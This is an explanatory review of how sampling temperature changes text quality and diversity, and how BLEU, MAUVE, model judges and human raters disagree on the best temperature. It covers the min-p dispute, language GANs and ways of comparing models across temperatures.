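For every model, MAUVE was higher for nucleus sampling than for plain sampling at T = 1, so more randomness doesn't always raise the score. The crowdworkers also preferred nucleus sampling. Greedy decoding scored almost zero because about nine in ten of its texts ended in repetition. People also gave greedy stories low ratings in the experiment by Wiher and colleagues. MAUVE therefore rules out a temperature of zero for open-ended text, while corpus BLEU can fail to do so.

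The study doesn't establish where between 0 and 1 the best temperature lies, for MAUVE or for people. The crowdworkers didn't judge greedy text or text sampled at intermediate temperatures. The nucleus thresholds, 0.9 for the two smaller models and 0.95 for the two larger ones, had the best MAUVE scores, so the metric had narrowed the options here too. Across the eight combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between MAUVE and the human scores was 0.86 for seeming human-like and 0.71 for being interesting, even after a cautious allowance for sampling noise. Much of that correlation could come from differences between the models, which are little help in choosing settings for any one of them.

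MAUVE scores and human judgments can also rank ways of generating text from the same model differently. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) examines contrastive search, which chooses among the few most probable tokens and avoids those that would cause repetition. On Wikipedia text, contrastive search scored clearly lower on MAUVE than every other method except greedy decoding, even though people had judged its output favourably. Contrastive search makes no random choices, so it gives one text per prompt, and people may like that text even if it isn't typical of human writing.

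The most direct evidence of a disagreement over temperature itself comes from the HUSE experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues. People rated the output higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1.0, but the overall score, which also depends on diversity, was higher at 1.0.

### The temperature of human writing

Two recent studies support the idea that matching human text requires a temperature near 1. Neither collected ratings, so their results have to be compared with raters' choices from other experiments.

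In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) studied whether changes in sampling could fool software that detects machine-written text. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write a counterpart to each text at each of 37 sampling settings. They then compared the vocabulary of the output from each setting with that of the human texts.

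One of their measures, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the share of distinct words to fall below 72%. Another, Simpson's index, is the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same. More varied writing has a higher MTLD and a lower Simpson's index.

| Text | MTLD | Simpson's index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 0.66% | 14.3 |
| T = 0.5 | 28.2 | 0.96% | 2.6 |
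| T = 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.87% | 4.1 |
| T = 0.9 | 70.2 | 0.73% | 11.1 |
| T = 1.0 | 121.4 | 0.57% | 38.1 |
| T = 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.22% | 612.5 |

On all five diversity measures that Dubois and colleagues report, including three that the table omits, T = 0.9 is closer to the human value than T = 1.0, although they name T = 1.0 as the closest match. On MTLD and Simpson's index, the human value falls about halfway between the two, which would put the best match near 0.95. Setting the temperature too high does much more harm than setting it too low. The text is already turning into nonsense at T = 1.1, while at T = 0.7 the problem is repetitive vocabulary.

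Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, approached the question from the other direction. Given a text that already exists, he asked which temperature would make a model most likely to have written it. At each position, the model assigns a score to every possible token, including the one the writer actually used. The best estimate of T is the value at which

sum of the scores of the tokens used = sum of the average scores expected at temperature T

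Suppose a model always gives the tokens A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a writer uses A six times in ten, B three times and C once. The writer's average score is 1.5. At T = 1, the model's expected average is 1.58, so the writer is a little less predictable than the model at that temperature. At T = 1.2, the expected average is 1.5, so the text has an estimated temperature of 1.2.

Mikhaylovskiy applied the method to 300 texts from each of nine collections, using Qwen3 14B Base, a model without assistant training. The averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news, with 1.01 for poetry, 1.02 for film reviews and 1.06 for Wikipedia articles.

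The way language models are trained makes these results less surprising. Mikhaylovskiy points out that training aims to reproduce the probabilities of human text, so a well-trained model should estimate the temperature of human text as 1. The estimate also depends on the model, and some fine-tuned models, particularly those trained for step-by-step reasoning, consistently overestimated the temperature of text generated by other models. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the fine-tuned models' narrower probability distributions. For an assistant model, the temperature that best matches the variety of human text could therefore be above 1.

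Raters tend to prefer lower temperatures than automatic metrics do. In the older experiments on dialogue, they preferred 0.5 over 1.0, and Zhang and colleagues found that plain sampling at T = 1 got the lowest ratings of all. These experiments used different models and tasks, so subtracting the raters' preferred temperature from the metrics' would not reliably measure the size of the gap.

One reason is that Mikhaylovskiy's estimates describe a model reading human-written text. When the model generates, it continues its own text, and after an odd word its probabilities may no longer resemble those of a human writer. So a temperature of 1 can be right for each token in a human text and still produce worse text than people write.

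Another reason is that much human writing is mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues note that ordinary training encourages a model to imitate all its examples, including the poor ones. A model that matched people perfectly would write poor summaries as often as people do, and raters have no reason to want that. The labelers in that study often preferred a model's summary at T = 0 to the one a person had written.

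### Does BLEU ever select a higher temperature than people do?

None of the studies that report both BLEU scores and human choices over a range of temperatures contains a convincing example of BLEU peaking at a higher temperature than the one raters prefer. This could happen in principle, for instance because of the brevity penalty.

The closest cases in the data of Gonella and colleagues are German and English with the guidelines in the prompt, two of the ten combinations of language and version. BLEU peaked at T = 0.4 for each language, while both annotators chose 0.2 most often.

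| Language | BLEU, T = 0.4 | BLEU, T = 0.2 | Choices, T = 0.4 | Choices, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.172 | 0.167 | 17 | 26 |
| English | 0.233 | 0.232 | 8 | 30 |

The differences in BLEU are 0.005 and 0.001, and with only one random draw per event, a second run could easily reverse the order. The English annotator's preference was much clearer. A team that used BLEU to choose the English temperature would have gained nothing measurable in BLEU and ended up with a temperature that its own annotator chose in only 8 of 50 cases.

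*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) reports that BLEU scores for translations by Llama 2 and Qwen models were nearly constant across the temperature range. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording declined at high temperatures, although their best setting was not always T = 0. When BLEU varies this little, the temperature with the highest score is largely a matter of chance and could be higher or lower than the one people prefer.

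Human choices are noisy as well. For the Greek warnings with guidelines, T = 0.2 beat T = 0.4 by 24 choices to 22, which is no real preference. In the news experiment by Zhang and colleagues, five people judged each task, and their agreement on which text was better had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A study that finds different best temperatures for BLEU and for people needs enough judgements to show that the difference would hold if the study were repeated.

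The opposite error, in which BLEU selects too low a temperature, seems more likely for tasks where variety matters. *PARAN* (2025), which covers automatic replies to food-delivery reviews, reports that BLEU fell and the variety of word pairs increased as the temperature rose. Selecting on BLEU alone would have favoured the lowest temperatures. The researchers instead weighed precision against diversity and chose temperatures from 0.2 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These choices reflect how much they valued variety, and customers or restaurant owners might have chosen differently.

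## Do model judges choose temperatures better than BLEU does?

A model judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. It suits open-ended tasks better than BLEU because it needs no reference text, and it reliably rejects temperatures high enough to make text incoherent. There is much less evidence that it can pick the better of two temperatures when both produce readable text. Their scores often differ by less than the margin of error, and a new random seed or a correction for length can change which temperature scores higher.

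### What changes when a judge replaces BLEU

Using a model judge changes only the scoring step of the sweep. The judge receives the task and some criteria, then either rates one output or picks the better of two, as a human rater would. In comparisons, the score is usually the win rate against a fixed baseline, such as the same model's outputs at T = 1.

Unlike BLEU, a model judge can give full marks to a translation that shares few word sequences with the reference. It can also mark down "The town will flood the river tonight", which scored 0.82 on BLEU in the earlier example.

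Like average BLEU, a model judge's average ratings and win rates don't reward variety, because they are linear in the evaluated model's output probabilities. A researcher could show the judge several outputs at once and ask how different they are, but that would produce a second score, and the researcher would have to decide how much weight to give it.

Length also remains a problem, because BLEU penalises short outputs and model judges tend to favour long ones. AlpacaEval, a widely used judging program, therefore reports a length-adjusted win rate next to the raw one. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) used AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, to evaluate creative writing by an open model, openchat-3.5. For each setting, they made about 700 comparisons with the model's outputs at T = 1.

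| Temperature | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 1,765 | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| T = 0.8 | 1,797 | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| T = 1 | 1,902 | 50% (baseline) | 50% (baseline) |

The raw win rate is highest at T = 1, and the adjusted win rate is highest at T = 0.8. The margin of error is about ±3.7 percentage points, so neither result is conclusive.

Another difficulty is that judges give most outputs similar scores when rating them one at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that response. Ties were also frequent. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the preferred response of a pair a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B did so 16.9% of the time.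 Averaging over hundreds of outputs reduces the noise, but it can't reveal differences that don't affect the judge's scores.

### Agreement at low, medium and high temperature

A judge's agreement with people may also depend on the temperature used to generate the text. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a very small GPT-2 model answer 100 questions at three temperatures. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times using a fixed set of criteria. The table shows how each judge's scores correlated with the average human score, and the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human one.

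| Generator's temperature | LLaMA-3-8B, correlation | LLaMA-3-8B, average gap | Qwen2.5-7B, correlation | Qwen2.5-7B, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.165 | 32.0 | 0.314 | 22.1 |
| Medium | 0.372 | 26.8 | 0.436 | 19.1 |
| High | 0.264 | 24.3 | 0.184 | 14.7 |

Both judges agreed most with people at the medium temperature, but each figure comes from only about 100 answers. A rough 95% interval for LLaMA's correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.35 at low temperature and from 0.19 to 0.53 at medium. The difference could be due to chance, and Tiwari treats it as descriptive.

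It is clearer that all six correlations are low. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.967, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low correlations. Repeating the judgement wouldn't have revealed the problem, because LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times.

A low correlation doesn't by itself mean that a judge will pick the wrong temperature. The correlations describe how a judge ranks answers within one temperature, while a sweep compares averages between temperatures. Write b(T) for the judge's average score minus the human average at temperature T. Then

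judge's gap between T₁ and T₂ = human gap + b(T₁) − b(T₂)

A model judge that scores every output 20 points too high still picks the right temperature, because the error is the same at every temperature. Only a bias that changes with temperature can lead to the wrong choice.

Both judges overrated the answers on average, LLaMA by 23.0 points and Qwen by 9.5, and both differed most from the human scores at low temperature. If the larger gap there came from overrating, a temperature sweep scored by these judges would be biased towards low temperatures by several points. This is conjecture, because Tiwari reports the direction of the error only for all temperatures combined. The model that generated the answers was also far weaker than any current model.

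### Why widely spaced temperatures make agreement easy

Stronger judges can look much better. In *Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada et al., 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to each of 500 creative prompts at T = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ranked the three responses by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. Three co-authors ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts without knowing which temperature had produced which response. The judges' averaged ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.83 with the human majority, compared with 0.77 between pairs of human raters.

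Most of that agreement comes from the responses at T = 1.5. GPT-4o put them last on 499 of 500 prompts and Gemini on all 500, and the human raters did so on essentially every prompt they ranked. For three items without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item. If a judge and a person both put T = 1.5 last, ρ is 1 when they agree about the other two temperatures and 0.5 when they disagree. A judge that tossed a coin between 0.3 and 0.8 would therefore average 0.75.

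Ties make the number even less informative. If the judge always ties 0.3 and 0.8, ρ is 0.87 on every prompt, whichever one the person prefers. That judge could never choose between the two temperatures, yet it would score higher than the real judge's 0.83. Averaging two judges' ranks also produces ties, because the ranks cancel when the judges disagree about 0.3 and 0.8. This may partly explain why the averaged judge agreed with the human majority better than people agreed with one another.

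Parupudi and colleagues tested a simple statistic, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability at its more certain steps. Its correlation with the human majority was 0.870, although they report that statistics of this kind don't separate T = 0.3 from T = 0.8.

A team is much more likely to choose between 0.3 and 0.8 than to consider 1.5. GPT-4o ranked 0.8 first on 293 prompts and 0.3 first on 217, with ties counted toward both temperatures, and Gemini's totals were 321 and 248. A sweep with either judge would therefore select 0.8. Every human rater's average ranks for the two temperatures were within 0.05 of each other, so people had no clear preference for the judges to match. If the raters gave no ties, their correlation of 0.77 implies that two of them ranked 0.3 and 0.8 in the same order on only about 54% of prompts.

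### The min-p dispute

The argument over a sampling method called min-p shows how judge scores and human ratings can support a claim about high temperatures, and how the support can weaken on inspection. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to keep text coherent when the temperature is high. At each step it keeps a token only if

pᵢ ≥ b × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and b is a threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.1. The software applies the temperature first, then removes the tokens that fail the test and rescales the rest. In terms of the model's scores, the rule keeps tokens for which

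z_max − zᵢ ≤ T × log(1/b)

With b = 0.1, the rule keeps tokens that score up to 2.3 below the top token at T = 1 and up to 3.5 below it at T = 1.5. This cutoff doesn't depend on how many other tokens there are, whereas nucleus sampling can include many unlikely tokens at high temperatures, because thousands of them can together hold enough probability.

In one of the paper's examples, the model completes a definition of a rainbow and gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1. At T = 3 this falls to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling also allows "water" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light", at 81%, and "sunlight", at 19%.

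The judge results seemed to show that min-p makes high temperatures useful. Of nearly 40 settings that GPT-4 Turbo judged, min-p with b = 0.1 at T = 1.5 had the highest win rate against plain sampling at T = 1, at 56.5%. Nucleus sampling at T = 1.5 with p at 0.9 or above won at most 2% of its comparisons, so the judge easily detected the breakdown that min-p prevents.

The 56.5% is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same setting with another random seed, and it won 52.9%. That change is larger than most differences between the leading settings. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's score. If ten settings were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the top score would be about three points too high on average.

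The human study used Llama 3 70B and the prompt "Write me a creative story?". The 54 people who remained after attention checks read three short samples for each setting and rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Everyone read the same samples, so the standard errors reflect differences among raters but not how much the result might have changed with another three samples. The original paper reported that min-p consistently scored higher than nucleus sampling.

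Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, went back to the raw data and found several problems:

- The paper had left out the ratings of plain sampling, a third of all the scores.
- The original test pooled every setting, including nucleus sampling at p = 0.1, which allows so little randomness that its diversity ratings were around 2.
- Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the more diverse settings, comparing min-p with both rivals on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. Only one survived a correction for running 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. It was the comparison with plain sampling on quality at T = 3.
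- In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than min-p.

They also criticised the judge scores. The search tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. At T = 1, the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for nucleus sampling. The two nucleus sampling scores differed by only 0.4 points, and the revised paper gives the higher one.

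Nguyen and colleagues responded in that revision by adding the missing ratings and running a second human study, with one full-length story per setting. They also explained that the software in the first study applied the temperature after removing unlikely tokens instead of before, which weakens the effect of both min-p and nucleus sampling at high temperatures. The table compares plain sampling with min-p at b = 0.05 in the two studies.

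| Setting | Quality, first study | Diversity, first study | Quality, second study | Diversity, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, plain | 7.96 | 7.66 | 7.20 | 6.50 |
| T = 1, min-p | 8.02 | 7.74 | 7.33 | 6.63 |
| T = 2, plain | 7.85 | 7.57 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| T = 2, min-p | 7.98 | 7.96 | 6.03 | 5.80 |
| T = 3, plain | 6.83 | 7.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| T = 3, min-p | 7.57 | 7.66 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

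The revised paper gives min-p's diversity at T = 2 in the second study as 7.80, which would be the highest diversity rating in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data, and the table uses their figure. With 5.80, both quality and diversity fell when the temperature rose from 1 to 2.

Min-p clearly helps at T = 2, where plain sampling collapses, but someone free to choose the temperature has little reason to set it that high. The highest quality rating in the second study was 7.57, for min-p with b = 0.1 at T = 1. Plain sampling at the same temperature scored as high as 7.43, a difference well within the margin of error. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly conclude that min-p may help at high temperatures, but that the text there is worse than at ordinary ones.

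The order of operations can't explain why ratings of plain sampling also fell sharply between the two studies, since plain sampling removes no tokens. The longer stories and new instructions may have contributed. In the first study, people gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to a T = 3 passage with phrases such as "water cascader down massive cavern". ChatGPT and Claude gave it 3 or 4, so in this case the model judges seem to have assessed the text more carefully than the people did. Nguyen and colleagues then told the second study's raters to read closely and penalise incoherence.

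The diversity ratings are hard to interpret in both studies. In the first, the scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", which mixes interest with diversity. In the second, raters saw a single story per setting, so they couldn't tell how much the outputs differed from one another.

The human studies can't confirm or refute the judge's choice of T = 1.5, because neither tested that temperature and their stories came from a different model. With b = 0.1, people in the second study rated quality at 7.57 for T = 1 and 7.50 for T = 2, which suggests that 1.5 might do about as well as 1 but doesn't suggest it would do better. A different judge in the same paper, GPT-4o, scored min-p stories by two smaller models much lower for creativity at T = 2 than at T = 0.5.

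### The sampling method can change the judge's choice

In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) proposed another way to remove unlikely tokens, which doesn't require the user to set a threshold. It keeps the tokens whose probability is at least Σpᵢ², the chance that two independent draws give the same token. For the three-token example with scores 2, 1 and 0, this cutoff is 0.51 at T = 1 and 0.39 at T = 2. At both temperatures, only A passes, so doubling the temperature doesn't change which token is chosen. More tokens pass when the model is less certain.

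A model judge compared stories for 100 writing prompts with stories from plain sampling at T = 1. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates.

| Model and method | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, nucleus | 62.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, min-p | 57.5% | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, p-less | 55.1% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B, nucleus | 65.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, min-p | 66.5% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
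| Mistral-7B, p-less | 68.9% | 67.0% | 60.3% |

Choosing the temperature by the judge's scores gives T = 2 for Llama-2 and T = 1 for Mistral with p-less sampling, and T = 1 for both models with nucleus sampling. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so the scores are strong evidence against nucleus sampling at T = 1.5 but only weak evidence about the best temperature for p-less sampling.

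Tan and colleagues also had three of the paper's authors and three other people compare Llama-2 stories from p-less at T = 2 with those from plain sampling at T = 1. The p-less story won the majority vote in 58.8% of pairs, excluding ties. The judge also favored p-less, but with only about 70 pairs, the human result could be due to chance. The raters saw p-less stories at only one temperature, so the study can't show whether people would also have chosen T = 2 over T = 1 for p-less.

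### Do judges favour predictable text?

A model judge that prefers predictable text would bias a sweep towards low temperatures. People may also prefer predictable text, which is called typicality bias, and a judge trained on their choices could learn the same preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did. They then tested whether assistant training strengthens this preference, using the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr models whose stories they had found to become more predictable.

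At each stage of training, the researchers had a model compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. They then estimated how far this probability shifted towards the more predictable story when length was held fixed.

Training barely changed the judges' preference for more predictable stories. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, but the upper bound on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. Training did make judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories.

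This evidence concerns what training adds, but a judge can prefer predictable text before any assistant training. The OLMo-2 base model's probability moved about 5.7 points towards the more predictable story for each nat per token of difference (a nat is a unit of log-probability using natural logarithms). The stories in a pair differed by only about 0.4 nats on average, but temperature can make a larger difference. In the detection study by Dubois and colleagues, perplexity rose from 4.1 at T = 0.7 to 11.1 at T = 0.9, a difference of one nat per token. As a very rough extrapolation, such a judge would favour the lower-temperature text by about six points, enough to decide many of the sweeps above. The preference could be for the text's predictability or for other qualities that go with it.

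The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested each judge by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative, and one Zephyr model picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A small judge like this, scoring a temperature sweep for creativity, could select a temperature that produces incoherent text. The much larger judges that Parupudi and colleagues used, which had explicit instructions to penalise incoherence, didn't make this mistake.

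### BLEU with better references

BLEU may also perform closer to model judges than its reputation suggests. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. It scored each answer by BLEU against references written by other language models. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which are judges trained on human preferences to score answers, reached about 77%. Always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1%.

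The references account for much of this result. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, which was worse than choosing by length. Using BLEU with a strong model's answer as the reference is partly a form of model judging, because the facts and format it rewards come from that model. The method did poorly on mathematics, where the same solution can be written in many ways. Agreement also fell when the references were much longer or shorter than the answers.

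These pairs came from different models, so their answers can differ for many reasons besides temperature. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two summaries by one model at one temperature, ROUGE agreed with people only about 57% of the time. The judge's lead of about three points over BLEU in Chatbot Arena could be larger, smaller or reversed in a temperature sweep. None of the studies in this section scored the same sweep with BLEU, a judge and human raters. Chang and colleagues found that averaging BLEU with a reward model agreed with users more often than either score alone, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes.

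## What does the disagreement mean for comparing models?

A test at one temperature measures the combination of model and temperature, so the ranking can reverse at another temperature. In the best-known case, models called language GANs seemed to write better than ordinary language models until researchers lowered the ordinary models' temperature. The risk is greatest in open-ended writing, while on questions with short answers, most models' scores change little across ordinary temperatures. If the temperature that gives the best metric score differs from the one human raters prefer, choosing between them can also change which model ranks first.

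### Two rankings from one model

In this invented example, model B is a copy of model A with every token score doubled. Dividing the doubled scores by T gives the same result as dividing the original scores by T/2, so B at T = 0.6 samples from the same distribution as A at T = 0.3. Raters judge quality on a scale from 1 to 7, and diversity ranges from 0 to 1.

| Temperature | A, quality | A, diversity | B, quality | B, diversity |
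|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.30 | 6.2 | 0.15 |
| T = 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| T = 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.50 |

Model A wins at T = 0.3 and Model B wins at T = 1.0, even though the two have the same abilities and each scores 6.6 at its own best temperature. More raters would only make both results more certain.

Preference training can sharpen a model's probabilities much as doubling its scores would, although real models differ in more than the scale of their scores. The best temperature can also depend on model size, as it did for book summaries, so comparing models at the same temperature can put one at a disadvantage.

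### How language GANs seemed to win

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator writes text, and a discriminator tries to distinguish that text from human text. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token of human text, but when they generate, they have to continue their own text. Researchers called this mismatch exposure bias and suspected that it caused poor writing. GANs looked like a remedy because the generator learns from its own output.

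SeqGAN, published in 2017, set the pattern for testing text GANs. One test used synthetic data generated by a small network with random weights, called the oracle. The probability the oracle assigns to any text can be computed exactly, so researchers scored each model by the average negative log-likelihood of its outputs under the oracle, where lower is better. The other test was corpus BLEU on real text. Both measure only quality, so neither penalises repetition. Several more text GANs followed, and most of their papers also reported only quality.

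*Language GANs Falling Short*, by Massimo Caccia and colleagues (2018), compared the published GAN scores on the synthetic test with those of an ordinary model at three temperatures.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, T = 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

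The ordinary model came last at T = 1.0 but beat every GAN at T = 0.4. Its best score, 4.58, came at T = 0.001, where it writes the same sequence over and over. A model that does this is useless, so the result is mainly evidence against the metric.

GAN training has an effect rather like lowering the sampling temperature. Caccia and colleagues tracked a generator's entropy and found that it dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training started. Earlier comparisons had in effect compared GANs whose output distributions were already sharpened with a model whose distribution was not.

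On news text, they measured BLEU and self-BLEU with sequences of up to five words. Higher BLEU and lower self-BLEU are better.

| Text | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model at T = 0.8 beats LeakGAN on both scores. It has much higher BLEU than SeqGAN but is less varied, so this one temperature doesn't show which of the two is better. A full temperature sweep shows that the ordinary model is better, because at higher temperatures it becomes as varied as SeqGAN and still has higher BLEU.

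Caccia and colleagues found that ordinary models had a better combination of quality and diversity than the GANs at every point they compared in their sweeps. The closest rival was a related method, cooperative training, which matched the ordinary model on synthetic data but did worse on real text. The tuning favoured the GANs, since the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the ordinary model. Two other teams, those of Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and Danial Alihosseini, reached the same conclusion with temperature sweeps in 2019.

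These are all automatic scores, and BLEU was a poor measure of sentence quality. At about T = 0.95, the ordinary model's BLEU equalled that of real news, but its sentences often made little sense. To get good sentences consistently, the researchers had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice that of real news. The results are strong evidence against the published GAN claims because they use the same kind of score that had supported those claims, but they are weaker evidence of what readers would have preferred.

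### Comparing whole curves

*Language GANs Falling Short* addresses this problem by generating text from every model at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve. In the invented example, A and B have the same curve and differ only in where a given temperature puts them on it, so the plot correctly shows that they are equally good.

If one model's curve lies above another's at every level of diversity, the first model is better for any use that those two scores describe. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on the diversity the task needs. Suppose a third model, C, gets these ratings when its temperature is set to match A's diversity.

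| Diversity | A, quality | C, quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

C is better for a task that needs one good answer, such as a translation, and A is better for a tool that suggests many story ideas. Caccia and colleagues mention the area under the curve as a way to get a single number. Here A scores better on the area between 0.30 and 0.80, even though C is the better choice for translation. The area also depends on the range chosen.

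Plotting a curve across temperatures for each model takes many human ratings. Nadeem and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings per setting, so comparing two models at five temperatures each would take 50,000.

The same problem also arises with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Researchers usually score small ones by generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another model. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared three such models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, under three sets of temperatures. No model's temperature changed by more than 0.1 between sets, but the rankings were completely different.

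The reason follows from the definition. With q for the model's distribution and p for the distribution of the model doing the scoring,

log(generative perplexity) = KL(q‖p) + H(q)

A model can therefore lower its perplexity just by lowering its entropy H, without getting closer to p. If H falls by 0.3 and the KL divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by 26%, since exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. With 128 refinement steps, the three models' entropies differed by 0.24 to 0.39 within each set of temperatures, which is enough to shift perplexity by about that much.

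Pynadath and colleagues also recommend comparing curves, either at equal entropy or at equal perplexity. The choice affects which model ranks first, because Duo did best when they matched models to the entropy of human web text, and CANDI did best when they matched them to its perplexity. They calculate entropy from how often each token occurs in a text, and the method assumes that this measure ranks models the same way as the entropy of whole texts would.

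*Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the idea by reporting each method at the temperature that brings its entropy closest to 5.44, the entropy of human text. The paper's error estimates leave out the uncertainty from choosing the temperature, so small gaps between methods are less certain than they look.

### One temperature for every model

The simplest rule is to run every model at the same temperature, which shows how they compare at that setting. The result is easy to reproduce, and nobody can favour a model by tuning its temperature more carefully.

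On many tests, the choice of shared temperature hardly matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared T = 0 with each vendor's recommended temperature and found no significant difference for any of 11 models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four models answered 1,094 factual questions at T = 0 and T = 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

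A shared temperature can still lower one model's score much more than the others'. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested question answering at four temperatures from 0 to 1. Most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02, but on one dataset Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1.

Rankings by diversity can change far more. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Each model's score is the average surprise of its answers, in bits, given the other models' answers, so a model that says "oak" when nearly all the others do scores low. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits at T = 1, among the highest, and 0.94 at T = 0, the lowest of all. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 but stayed first. The rankings at the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.79.

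That correlation might be lower if every model had used the requested temperature. Parikh found that 47 of the 105 services didn't apply T = 0, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. The true number may be somewhat lower, because a service counted as applying the setting only if its answers became clearly less varied, and answers that are already repetitive can't become much less varied. Even so, a researcher who sends the same temperature to every model can't assume that every model uses it.

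This also makes some evidence of stability harder to interpret. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, asked 55 models for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The models' scores at different temperatures correlated at 0.80 to 0.93. Even at T = 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, as Parikh did, so some temperature requests may have had no effect.

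### The best temperature for each model

Tuning each model separately shows how well it can do on a given measure when carefully set up. In the invented example, this policy correctly shows A and B tied at 6.6.

Tuning each model's temperature also makes the result depend more on the measure. If the score measures only quality, tuning can lead to a temperature of 0.001 and a model that repeats itself, as it did on the oracle test. If the score measures only diversity, the highest temperature scores best even when the text is nonsense, so a fixed temperature is a sensible safeguard. Tuning on a measure that counts both, such as HUSE, may lead to a different temperature from tuning on average ratings, and so favour a different model.

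Suppose a team uses BLEU to choose the temperature for two models, gets T = 0.2 for both, and then asks people which model is better. If raters like the first model best at 0.2 and the second at 0.6, the comparison puts the second at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability. The team could report that people prefer the first model when they only dislike the second model's temperature. Tuning each model's temperature on human ratings would avoid this but costs much more. A metric can also misrank models when it and people favour the same temperature, as ROUGE did with summarisation models.

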